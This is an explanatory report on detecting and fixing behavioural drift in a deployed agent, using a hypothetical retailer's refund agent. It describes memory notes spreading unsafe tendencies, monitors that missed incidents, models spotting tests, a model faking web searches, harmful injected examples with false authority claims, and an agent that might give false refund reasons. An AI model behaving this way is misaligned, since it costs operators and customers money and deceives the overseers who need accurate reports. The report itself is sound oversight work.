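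### How strong the replies are

In replies on an AI alignment forum, critics of Mallen's argument say that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than training. A store of notes goes through fewer rounds of selection than weights do in training, and each note can affect behavior only through weights that training has already shaped. Even a deliberate search might not find a text that turns current models into long-term schemers. Notes that favor long-term plans are also at a disadvantage, because a note that gets reused today will spread faster than one that only helps in six months. On this view, overseers should expect memory to spread faults they have already seen in training, such as careless work and cheating, before it spreads a desire for power.

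This reply is persuasive for an agent like the retailer's, whose memory consists of readable notes. It depends on memories remaining text and weights remaining fixed, and it is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training but did nothing comparable afterwards. Defenders of Mallen's view answer that a deployed agent can affect projects that its later instances will continue, which gives it more reason to consider long-term consequences than a training exercise would. No experiment has settled which consideration matters more. But Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe after harmless tasks without any sign of a hostile aim. That result fits the critics' prediction, though the same decline in safety would still cost the retailer money.

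A second reply, which Anthropic partly relies on, is that current models plan too poorly over long periods to spread a hidden aim unnoticed. In the April report, Anthropic judged that getting around its internal monitoring would take more care and competence than Mythos Preview usually showed. The incidents it studied later are consistent with this. Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, but each instance pursued only its assigned task and did not try to coordinate with others or conceal what it did.

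Mallen accepts that poor planning is a barrier now and expects it to disappear soon. Poor planning also hinders only the kinds of spread that need a plan. On OpenAI's message board in July 2026, agents drew one another into an attack mainly because they shared an immediate problem. The retailer's notes spread with even less planning, since the software automatically copies them into later sessions.

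Any lasting influence on a fixed-weight model has to pass through text that somebody can read, so it is easier to inspect than a change to the weights. However, this helps only if the channel carrying the text is on the overseer's list, somebody inspects it in time, and that person recognises the problem.

All three conditions can fail. Anthropic's April report acknowledges gaps in its monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four security incidents, which happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because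 that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Recognition is the hardest condition for the retailer to meet. Section 5.5.3 concerns large, unusual pieces of information, but the note "a refund closes a dispute quickly" is short and sounds like ordinary advice. An employee could read it every day without becoming suspicious.

Finally, because the weights are fixed, the operator can reset a deployment that goes wrong by deleting its memories and starting again from the model that passed the tests. The operator can also give a fresh copy the old memories and ask it what looks wrong, before those memories have affected much of its work. Both would be harder if the developer updated the weights during deployment.

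A reset works only if somebody notices that it's needed and finds every place where the influence is stored. Clearing the agent's notes leaves its comments in the repository and its messages in other agents' memories. It also can't recover refunds that customers have already spent. The causes may also remain, as they did when OpenAI replaced the server that held its agents' messages. If the retailer clears the memory in December but sends the agent the same disputes under the same prompt, the agent may well write the same note it wrote in October.

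## Measuring the influence in a live deployment

Before the retailer clears the agent's memory, the manager should find out how much of December's rise in refunds the memory caused. Comparing the monthly totals isn't enough, because the customers' requests also changed. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Remembering More, Risking More*, where an agent answered 1,867 emails from a mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period before the company collapsed. The agent's violations, such as passing on confidential information, increased as its memory grew, but they also increased for a copy with no memory, because the emails were changing.

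### The probe procedure

To separate the two, the retailer can give the agent the same test tasks, or probes, at regular intervals:

1. Record the full context of a sample of the agent's decisions. Each record should contain the text the model read, the source and time of each passage, the model version, the settings and the action taken. The engineer should also save a dated copy of the memory every month.
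2. Choose a fixed set of probes from real requests, some routine and some contested, and write down the right decision for each before running any of them.
3. Run every probe in three contexts. The empty context has September's instructions, the tools and the task, with no notes or earlier conversation. The live context has everything the software would supply today. The neutral context is the empty one plus irrelevant notes that match the live ones in length, position and introduction.
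4. Repeat the runs every month, and after any change to the prompt, the retrieval settings or the model version.
5. Compare the results separately for each kind of task.

The neutral context serves the same purpose as the padded prompts in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The runs must also leave the live deployment unchanged. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran their probes against read-only copies of the memory, so that no probe could add to it. The retailer also needs a dummy refund tool so that the test doesn't pay out real money.

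Suppose the contested probes give these results, ignoring sampling error for now:

| Improper refunds on contested probes | September | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral context | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Live context | 10% | 12% | 14% |

In December the live context adds 4 points. Irrelevant text of the same length adds 1, so the other 3 come from the live context's content. That content could include reworded instructions as well as notes, and a further run with December's instructions but no notes would separate their effects.

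If the rate in the empty context had also risen to 14%, the engineer should have looked for a new model version or a changed setting. If all three rates had stayed at 10% while the shop's records showed 14%, the likely explanation would have been that December's contested requests were harder than the probes, or that real sessions contained something the probes left out.

### Choosing probes and counting failures

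Al-Tawaha and colleagues used two sets of probes: a random sample of harmless requests, and a set of requests on which at least one memory system had already failed in a pilot run. The second set makes an effect easier to see, but its failure rates don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. The retailer could use a set like the second as an early warning and a random sample to estimate how large the problem is.

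A violation counted as caused by memory only if the agent's response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored item. Across eight memory systems for office assistants, agents with memory were less safe than the same agents without it, and the violation rate tended to rise as memory accumulated. Shuffling the order of past tasks made little difference, so the effect came mainly from what the memory contained.

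This rule counts only the cases that memory made worse, and tracing the content removes only some of the changes that happen by chance, so the retailer should count changes in both directions, as in the comparison of the two returns policies.

Where possible, the count should come from records of actions rather than a model's judgement of the reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique fake passwords in the files of a tool-using agent, then searched for them in its replies, the files it wrote and its tool-call log. An agent can keep a password out of its reply and still write it to a file. The dummy refund tool gives the retailer an equally clear record.

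Probes should also cover work unlike the work that produced the notes. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes during routine coding chores, and those notes raised unsafe actions in everyday-life scenarios about as much as in coding scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes raised the unsafe-action rate from below 1% to between 66% and 81%. These figures describe a stress test, because the test scenarios had much higher stakes than the chores. Ratings of the notes' scope did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, which is a reason to run probes even if somebody reads every note.

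Once the probes show that memory matters, the engineer can look for the note responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that neither a note's relevance nor its presence when a failure occurs shows that it caused the failure, because several related notes often appear together. The engineer has to rerun the probe without the note, as with any other suspect passage. This would take too long for every note retrieved during live work, but it can be done overnight for the few dozen probes whose results changed.

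### Splitting a change into mix and response

Probes measure how the agent's responses have changed. To find out how much of the rise in the shop's overall rate this explains, the manager has to combine the rates with the task mix. Suppose the records show the following:

| | Share of tasks, month 1 | Unsafe rate, month 1 | Share of tasks, month 2 | Unsafe rate, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 70% | 1% |
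| Contested | 10% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Total | | 1.9% | | 4.9% |

The overall rate is the sum of share times rate, so it rose by 3.0 points. To split the rise, the manager first changes the mix and keeps the old rates:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

The new mix alone therefore adds 1.8 points. Changing the contested rate from 10% to 14% at the new mix adds the other 1.2.

The split depends on which change the manager applies first. If the rates change first, the total at the old mix becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14% = 2.3%. The changed responses then account for 0.4 points of the rise and the mix for 2.6. The two answers differ by 0.8 points, which is the 20-point increase in the share of contested tasks multiplied by the 4-point increase in risk on each. This part of the rise occurs only when both changes happen, so neither order assigns it correctly.

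*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles this with Shapley values, which average a change's contribution over every possible order. Here that gives 2.2 points to the mix and 0.8 to the responses. The average is a fair summary, but a manager will probably want to know what reversing either change would save now, which the average doesn't show. Restoring the agent's old responses today would save 1.2 points, because today's mix has many contested tasks. Restoring the old mix instead would save 2.6. These savings overlap, so they add up to more than the total change of 3.0 points, and a report that promised both would overstate the possible saving.

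Neither split can separate the effect of October's note from the effect of harder disputes within the contested group, but the probes can. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) places such splits in a tradition dating from 1973 and notes that many methods give no confidence intervals.

### How many cases a comparison needs

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with separate samples, the retailer needs about

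n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases in each. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. For 10% against 14%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 cases per month. Only a tenth of month 1's tasks were contested, so the retailer would have to collect about 10,300 requests to find them.

Even then the result is rough. With 1,030 contested cases in each month, the 95% interval for the 4-point rise is about 1.2 to 6.8 points. The response part of the split is 0.3 times that rise, so it could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.0 points.

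Pairing can reduce the number. Let b be the share of probes that are unsafe only in the live context and c the share that are unsafe only in the empty one. The required number of probes, each run in both contexts, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 6% and c is 2%, the difference is again 4 points, but 385 probes are enough. Fewer are needed because so many probes get the same decision both times. If the two results for each probe were unrelated, b would be 12.6% and c 8.6%, and the formula would again give about 1,030. Pairing works only for probes, since the retailer can't repeat September's customer interactions in December.

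Frequent testing creates false alarms. If the retailer tests five kinds of task every month for a year at the 5% level, it should expect about three significant results even if nothing changes. Before acting on an alarm, the retailer can run fresh probes of the same kind to see whether the result repeats.

### Calibrating the test

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a set of probes as a measuring instrument that needs checking before use. A model's disposition is its stable tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Because this changed the models' weights, the experiment doesn't measure implicit supervision, but the retailer can still use Kaplan's method of measurement.

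The first check is a null test in which the same model answers every probe twice, so any difference between the two samples is noise. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept resources it doesn't need, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance.

An operator can't remove this noise by turning off random sampling. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, which should make a model pick its most likely words. GPT-4o mini still gave about seven different answers for every 30 runs (a ratio of 24%). Nicholson tested only two small models and compared only their wording, so decisions may vary much less.

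Kaplan then calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, this was about 3 points for a reasoning model that already gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points where answers varied more, and 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. A result of "no change" should include the smallest drift the test could detect. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested model's answers, and only 2% to 16% came from the model that scored them, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge.

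The retailer should run its probes in the three contexts side by side, because readings of an unchanged model differed by up to 3 points between servers. A preliminary run also supports comparing each kind of task separately, because the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points while the overall score across seven traits hardly moved.

### When reasoning hides the drift

Kaplan's most surprising finding came from Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. The table shows how far its rate of desirable answers on self-interest fell below that of a version trained only on correct advice.

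| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on, in points | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off, in points | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When the harmful share was 75%, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model that had changed a great deal. A few hundred tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid most of the drift. The model did not seem to be disguising bad intentions, because its reasoning was desirable about as often as its answers. Measurements of the model's internal activations also changed steadily with the harmful share.

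One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Kaplan's experiments don't settle which is right, and nobody has shown that the effect is as strong in larger models.

Kaplan also tested the effect of context by putting 100 harmful medical exchanges before each probe, written as if the unmodified model had given the answers. The model's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score after correct examples. But he ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting in which the drift from fine-tuning had not shown up, so it is weak evidence that such examples would have no effect with reasoning off. After the harmful examples, the model also left 55 of 790 probes unanswered because it reasoned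 until it reached its limit. It answered all of them after the correct examples, a difference that testers would miss if they discarded unanswered probes.

The retailer should run its probes at the reasoning setting the shop uses and at any lower setting it might switch to. If it later reduces reasoning to save money during the Christmas rush, results from the higher setting may no longer apply.

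### Replaying real traffic

Probes cover only the requests someone chose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a broader sample to forecast how OpenAI's models would behave after release. They took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates as forecasts. After release, they labelled real traffic in the same way to check the forecasts.

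For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made its final forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes.

Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests on prompts that had caused trouble before. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests.

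Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as the simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful for the rates that did change.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To trace such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that any difference from its actual behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in users' requests. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in how their software generated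 replies, which they say they have since fixed.

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The team used conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex programming agent, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. If the retailer's agent runs through the API, the main forecasts don't draw on traffic like its own. A sample of one million conversations will also probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million.

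Williams and colleagues also report that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other things during these periods, so users' requests may not have caused the variation. Even so, an operator who tests only when the model changes could miss much of it.

OpenAI changed the model while keeping the conversations fixed. The retailer can change the context instead, for example by replaying December's late returns through the same model with September's memory. It should first replay them with December's memory to check that the replay reproduces December's refund rate. If it doesn't, the replay itself is faulty.

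Order lookups complicate a replay because an order's status may have changed since December. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had a model simulate the tools' responses. The model had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a second model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without access to those resources, the figure was 11.6%. Both models were versions of GPT-5.4, so a different model might spot more of the simulations. The retailer has an easier task because it can return the stored result whenever the agent repeats a lookup.

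### Separating two signs of a test

A replay is useful only if the agent treats it like real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment may look artificial, with implausible tool results or an unnatural user, or the task itself may be suspicious, such as a request with an obvious opportunity for sabotage.

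To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took their institute's own Claude Code sessions, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in their test software. They then asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. Because the tasks matched, only the environment could reveal which transcript was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. When the researchers compared sabotage scenarios with real sessions, the models recognised the test more often, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes.

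If the environment makes the system suspicious, the test is misleading, but a tester can reduce that suspicion. When the task itself causes the suspicion, the test may still be accurate if the same task would look just as odd in real use. For example, if the retailer's agent suspects a trap whenever a customer asks for an unusually large refund, it will probably do so with real customers too.

OpenAI's replays also support using real material. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For replays, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

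Newer models are harder to convince that a simulated test is real. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, asked models whether a test transcript or a real one was more realistic. A perfect imitation would win half the time. Ordinary simulated tests won 10% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

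The first remedy is critique refinement. The simulator, a model that plays the user and the tools, drafts its next message. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft, and the simulator revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic version. With four parallel drafts and two rounds of revision, the three win rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. The second remedy runs the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages. In coding tests this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, and combining the two methods raised it further.

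A large gap remained even when the researchers recreated 50 real coding tasks. The better of the two methods won less than 20% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The near-chance results of Souly and colleagues therefore shouldn't reassure someone testing a newer model, although the two studies used different questions and test software.

Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, critique refinement lowered the tests' adherence to their original instructions from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had come largely from drastic actions in extreme situations, and the more realistic tests no longer created those situations. A fall in bad behaviour after such a revision may therefore mean that the test no longer measures what it was designed to measure. The retailer can avoid part of this problem because it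 owns the real software and has real requests, but it should still check that each revised probe contains the decision it was meant to test.

### The privacy cost

These measurements require keeping text that customers wrote for another purpose. A full context may include an address, a complaint and a long message about a dead parent, along with other people's details. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant at a medical practice that retrieves one patient's records while answering another. A log of the second patient's session would contain the first patient's records, and anyone deleting the first patient's data would also have to search other people's logs.

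The researchers who used real sessions limited what they used or shared. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details automatically and reported only aggregate figures. Ahlqvist and colleagues left donated Claude Code transcripts out of their public release, so outsiders can't fully repeat the comparisons that rely on them.

Privacy protections can affect the measurement. Customers who agree to logging may bring different disputes from those who refuse. Removing personal details can remove the cue that influenced the agent, such as a customer's remark about having 80,000 followers. The retailer could keep full contexts for a small random sample, restrict who can read them, delete them after a fixed period and keep only the counts for longer. For the permanent probes, it could replace real customers with invented ones. Before deleting the originals, it should run both versions of a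 few dozen cases. If the agent responds differently to the two versions, the rewriting has removed something that influenced it.

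## Choosing what to change and checking that it worked

Once the probes have shown what raised the rate of improper refunds, the manager can choose a remedy that acts on that cause. A remedy that leaves the cause in place may only appear to work. For example, if the cause is October's note and it stays in memory, a stricter sentence in the prompt could reduce improper refunds, but they would rise again when somebody shortens the prompt.

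| Cause found | Possible change | Main advantage | How it can fail | What would show the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Send one kind of request to staff or to a separate agent | Works at once and leaves the agent's other work alone | The difficult cases only move, or the software misroutes some of them | Error rates by kind of request, across staff and agents |
| Wording | Rewrite an instruction, or label text from other sources | Cheap, dated and easy to undo | Its effect fades in long sessions, or the agent applies it too widely | Probes late in long sessions, including requests the agent should grant |
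| Stored experience | Remove, check or expire notes | Removes the cause and leaves the prompt alone | Useful warnings disappear too, or the agent writes the same note again | Task success, and a regular search for new notes on the subject |
| Surroundings | Correct a file, limit who can write to it, or restrict a tool | Doesn't depend on the model following an instruction | The same text reaches the agent by another route | Logs of what the agent read before each bad decision |
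| The model itself | Constrain its activations, retrain it, replace it or withdraw it | Addresses a fault that appears even in an empty context | Other behaviour changes as well | The full set of probes, run again in every context |

Sending disputed returns to staff limits the damage while the engineer looks for a better remedy. The agent's overall refund rate will fall even if it would still handle each dispute as before, so the manager has to keep testing it on disputes before giving them back to the agent. If the cause is repetition within one session, the software can start a new session for each customer. This removes the earlier refunds from the context, but also removes anything useful, such as the news that a courier's tracking page is down.

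### Labelling supplied text as evidence

Liu and colleagues, who compared harmful answers presented as examples and as documents, also tested a remedy on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They added a system message that described the supplied text as untrusted evidence. Each user message contained the harmful answers and a request to continue them, and some falsely claimed that the request came from a higher authority. The researchers ran each user message twice, once with this system message and once with no system message.

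| Harmful responses, without → with the system message | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 53.3% → 0% | 49.5% → 0% |
| False claim of authority | 40.0% → 0% | 56.2% → 0% |

Each figure comes from 105 responses, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The model could have produced these results by ignoring the supplied text, which would make the remedy useless for an agent that needs to read documents. To check this, Liu and colleagues asked for a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted text. The model found it in all 64 cases with the system message, but one attack reduced this to 15 when the message was absent.

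In a second version, tags marked the untrusted text whether or not the system message was present. With the system message, harmful responses again fell to zero. With the tags alone, the false claim of authority produced harmful responses in 13% to 16% of cases, but the direct request still did so in nearly half. Tags may help against some attacks without an explanation, though the researchers didn't design the test to compare tagged and untagged prompts.

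The attacks were fixed and weren't adapted to get around the defence. The system message also identified the source of the text and gave the model a higher-priority instruction, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Liu and colleagues recommend the defence as a supplement to content checks and restricted tools.

This kind of label suits a customer's message or a web page better than the agent's own notes, because the retailer wants those notes to influence routine work. A similar label on the memories of Shao and colleagues' coding agent only partly restored the agent's refusals.

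### Reminders during a long conversation

An instruction can stay in the context and still lose its effect. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, gave four models a written description of a student with symptoms of ADHD and had them talk to a simulated friend for 28 turns. The study measured drift from an assigned character, whereas the earlier experiments measured drift from a model's default one. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms on an 18-item scale with a maximum score of 54.

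The researchers compared five kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. Some came at fixed points, and others only when the score had moved far enough from its first value. The percentages below show how much each kind slowed the decline after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work.

| Reminder | Timing | Decline slowed by | Average score, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27.5 → 7.6 |
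| Two general sentences | Fixed | 22% | 26.9 → 10.9 |
| Two general sentences | After drift | 27% | 26.6 → 10.6 |
| The full description again | Fixed | 35% | 26.3 → 13.2 |
| The full description again | After drift | 38% | 26.2 → 12.9 |
| Instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | After drift | 87% | 26.6 → 18.9 |

The 87% leaves out the early decline. Measured from the first rating, the average score with specific instructions fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, so the decline was about 61% smaller. That is still much better than the other reminders, but the same 18 items were used to guide the instructions and to measure their success, so the instructions may have improved the score more than they improved the portrayal. The target was each conversation's first score, so a poor portrayal at the start would have become the standard.

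Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The fixed schedule used three per conversation, while the general reminders triggered by drift had medians of four and five. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points between ratings if there was no reminder in between, and hardly changed if there was one. Part of that difference comes from the steep early decline, before any reminders were given.

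For the retailer, these results favour a specific reminder at the moment of decision over a general one every few turns. Before each refund, the software could insert a sentence such as "This return arrived on day 41; identify the exception that applies." The pending refund would trigger the reminder, so the retailer wouldn't need a second model to detect drift. But Leins and colleagues didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule, and deciding on a refund is a different task from playing a student. The retailer would have to test the sentence near the end of its longest sessions.

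### Filtering and deleting stored experience

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when software is more selective about what it stores. Their three agents answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. The software then added nothing, added every finished task, or added only those that passed a filter. One filter was a language model, and the other compared the agent's output with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

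| Tasks completed correctly | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Filtered by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Filtered by the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, though the difference for network attacks was negligible. The researchers attribute this to the way an agent's output most closely resembles a stored output when the two tasks are similar, so a wrong record leads to similar wrong answers, which the software also stores. Freezing the memory at a checked set of cases is a reasonable first remedy for a retailer without time to review new notes. The language-model filter is less dependable, since it did worse than a frozen memory on driving.

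Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved recently and records that had led to poor results when retrieved. Selective storage and deletion together improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

These figures measure task success, and a filter that improves it can make an agent less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that selecting memories purely on task performance gradually removes those critical to safety. A rule based on recent use would probably soon delete a note about a fraud that occurs twice a year. The note "a refund closes a dispute quickly" would survive if the retailer counts a closed dispute as a success. The retailer should therefore judge each record against the returns policy and exempt rare warnings from the deletion rule.

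It could also retrieve fewer notes for each task, in line with the results of *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Adding refusals to the store is less attractive because it can cause needless refusals. Waiting is unlikely to help, since none of the agents in that paper recovered on its own.

### Changing files, forms and tools

Changing an agent's environment is most useful where instructions have proved unreliable. More reasoning didn't consistently protect agents from preselected options, so the retailer should remove the preselection from its refund form. Asking models to explain how each source shaped their answer didn't reliably expose hidden influences either. If a customer's follower count should never matter, the software can delete it before the agent reads the message.

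The engineer also should not rely on the agent to judge what it brings into its environment. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models of 2025 failed to identify and reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. When the agents wrote tools for later use, more than 76% of cases involved a potential security weakness. If the engineer gives the agent a list of approved tools, the agent does not have to make this judgement.

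The refund tool could also enforce part of the policy by rejecting any refund after day 30 unless the agent supplies a permitted reason, such as a courier delay. The agent might then report a delay when there was none, so the engineer should compare the reasons with the courier's records. Otherwise, the engineer could see fewer refunds without a permitted reason and conclude that the change had worked, even if the agent was now giving false reasons.

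### Keeping activations within a range

If the fault is persona drift, someone with access to the model's internal activations can act on it directly. Lu and colleagues, who found the direction they call the Assistant Axis, developed a method called activation capping. At selected layers, the software replaces the activation vector h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and moves the position to 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. (These numbers are invented.)

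The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 responses, which the models gave as themselves and in other roles. This was close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers, and it didn't lower performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best combination of layers and threshold using these same tests, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller benefit. The attacks succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases before capping, depending on the model, so a reduction of this size still leaves many harmful answers. The capped models also gave more appropriate answers in replays of conversations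 about delusions and suicidal thoughts, but these were individual cases.

Neither model was among the most advanced, and neither used written reasoning in the tests. Lu and colleagues describe use in real products as an open challenge. A retailer that reaches its model through another company's servers usually can't change the activations. Capping probably wouldn't prevent improper refunds either, because a polite, methodical refund is typical assistant behaviour and might never fall below τ.

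### When to retrain or withdraw the model

Retraining is the better choice when the model makes too many errors even in an empty context, or when the fault keeps returning after the engineer removes each apparent cause. Retraining can have side effects, as it did for the small coding model that learned to resist false test results. The retailer should therefore repeat all its probes afterwards, with reasoning both on and off.

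The choice of training data can affect a model's safety. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on tasks and solutions they had generated themselves, and every one became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that practised on tasks chosen from its own failures lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and avoid phishing sites. If the retailer gave its supplier December's closed disputes as examples of success, training on them could build into the model's weights a tendency that the retailer could previously have removed by deleting a note.

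Withdrawal is the better choice when a single error could do irreversible harm and nothing outside the model would stop it. The operator can't safely wait for live evidence then, because the first failure in live use could do that harm. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful takes about 3,000 independent actions without a failure. A refund agent rarely poses that kind of danger. The retailer can also withdraw only the refund tool, so that the agent still answers questions while staff decide on refunds.

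### Guiding an agent with examples and tasks

An overseer can also use these influences deliberately. The retailer could put eight well-handled returns in the agent's context, give the agent routine orders after an upsetting conversation, or show the relevant policy beside the decision on the refund form. Each of these changes could support or replace a written instruction.

A written instruction is usually more precise than examples. "Refund a late return only if the courier caused the delay" covers cases the agent has never seen. Eight examples could fit many rules, and if every refunded item in them cost less than £50, the agent might treat price as a condition. Examples are more useful when the manager can recognise a good reply but can't define one, such as when the agent needs the right tone for a customer whose present arrived after a funeral.

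In some of their tests on Gemini, Liu and colleagues replaced harmful examples with a written description of a character who behaves that way. The description produced harmful responses in 69% of cases for finance and 42% for sports, compared with 41% and 23% for the examples. A description of a safe character produced no harmful responses. Written guidance was evidently the stronger influence here, but the examples came from only one set per subject, and the experiment didn't test whether the same holds for teaching good behaviour.

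Instructions are also easier to audit than selections of tasks or examples, because the retailer can record who wrote a prompt, when and why. A selection of tasks may leave only a routing rule as a record, and a selection of examples can hide a policy that nobody would approve in writing. For example, a manager could discourage legally required refunds by filling the agent's memory with refusals. To prevent this, the retailer can require a written statement of the intended behaviour before anyone chooses tasks or examples to encourage it.

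How long guidance lasts depends on more than whether the text stays in the context. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the description of the student stayed in the system prompt throughout, but the score still fell by almost three-quarters without reminders. Routine requests can return a drifting model to its default character, but another emotional message could move it away again. Examples may influence an agent for longer than intended if it imitates them and the software saves the results.

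The overseer can reduce the risk of teaching something unintended by using matched pairs of examples. Each return that ends in a refund should be paired with a similar one that is refused because it lacks the permitted reason. Prices, products and customers should vary across the pairs. A tester can then change those details in new cases and see whether the decisions change. For refunds, the overseer should start with the written rule and add examples only if the rule leaves errors and testing shows that the examples reduce them.

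### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the retailer's agent has begun refunding customers who report a problem but haven't asked for their money back, as the simulated service agent did in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Under the policy, the agent should offer a repair or replacement first. It refunded 2% of these customers in September and 9% in January. All figures in this example are invented.

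The manager first sends every unrequested refund to staff for approval. This limits the cost during the investigation, and the log still records what the agent tried to do. She then lists the possible causes:

- Customers may be reporting more serious problems than they did in September.
- In November an engineer added a line to the prompt asking the agent to settle disputes in one reply.
- The memory now contains three notes that recommend an early refund.
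- The order lookup has a new field that says "refund available".
- The supplier may have changed the model or its settings.

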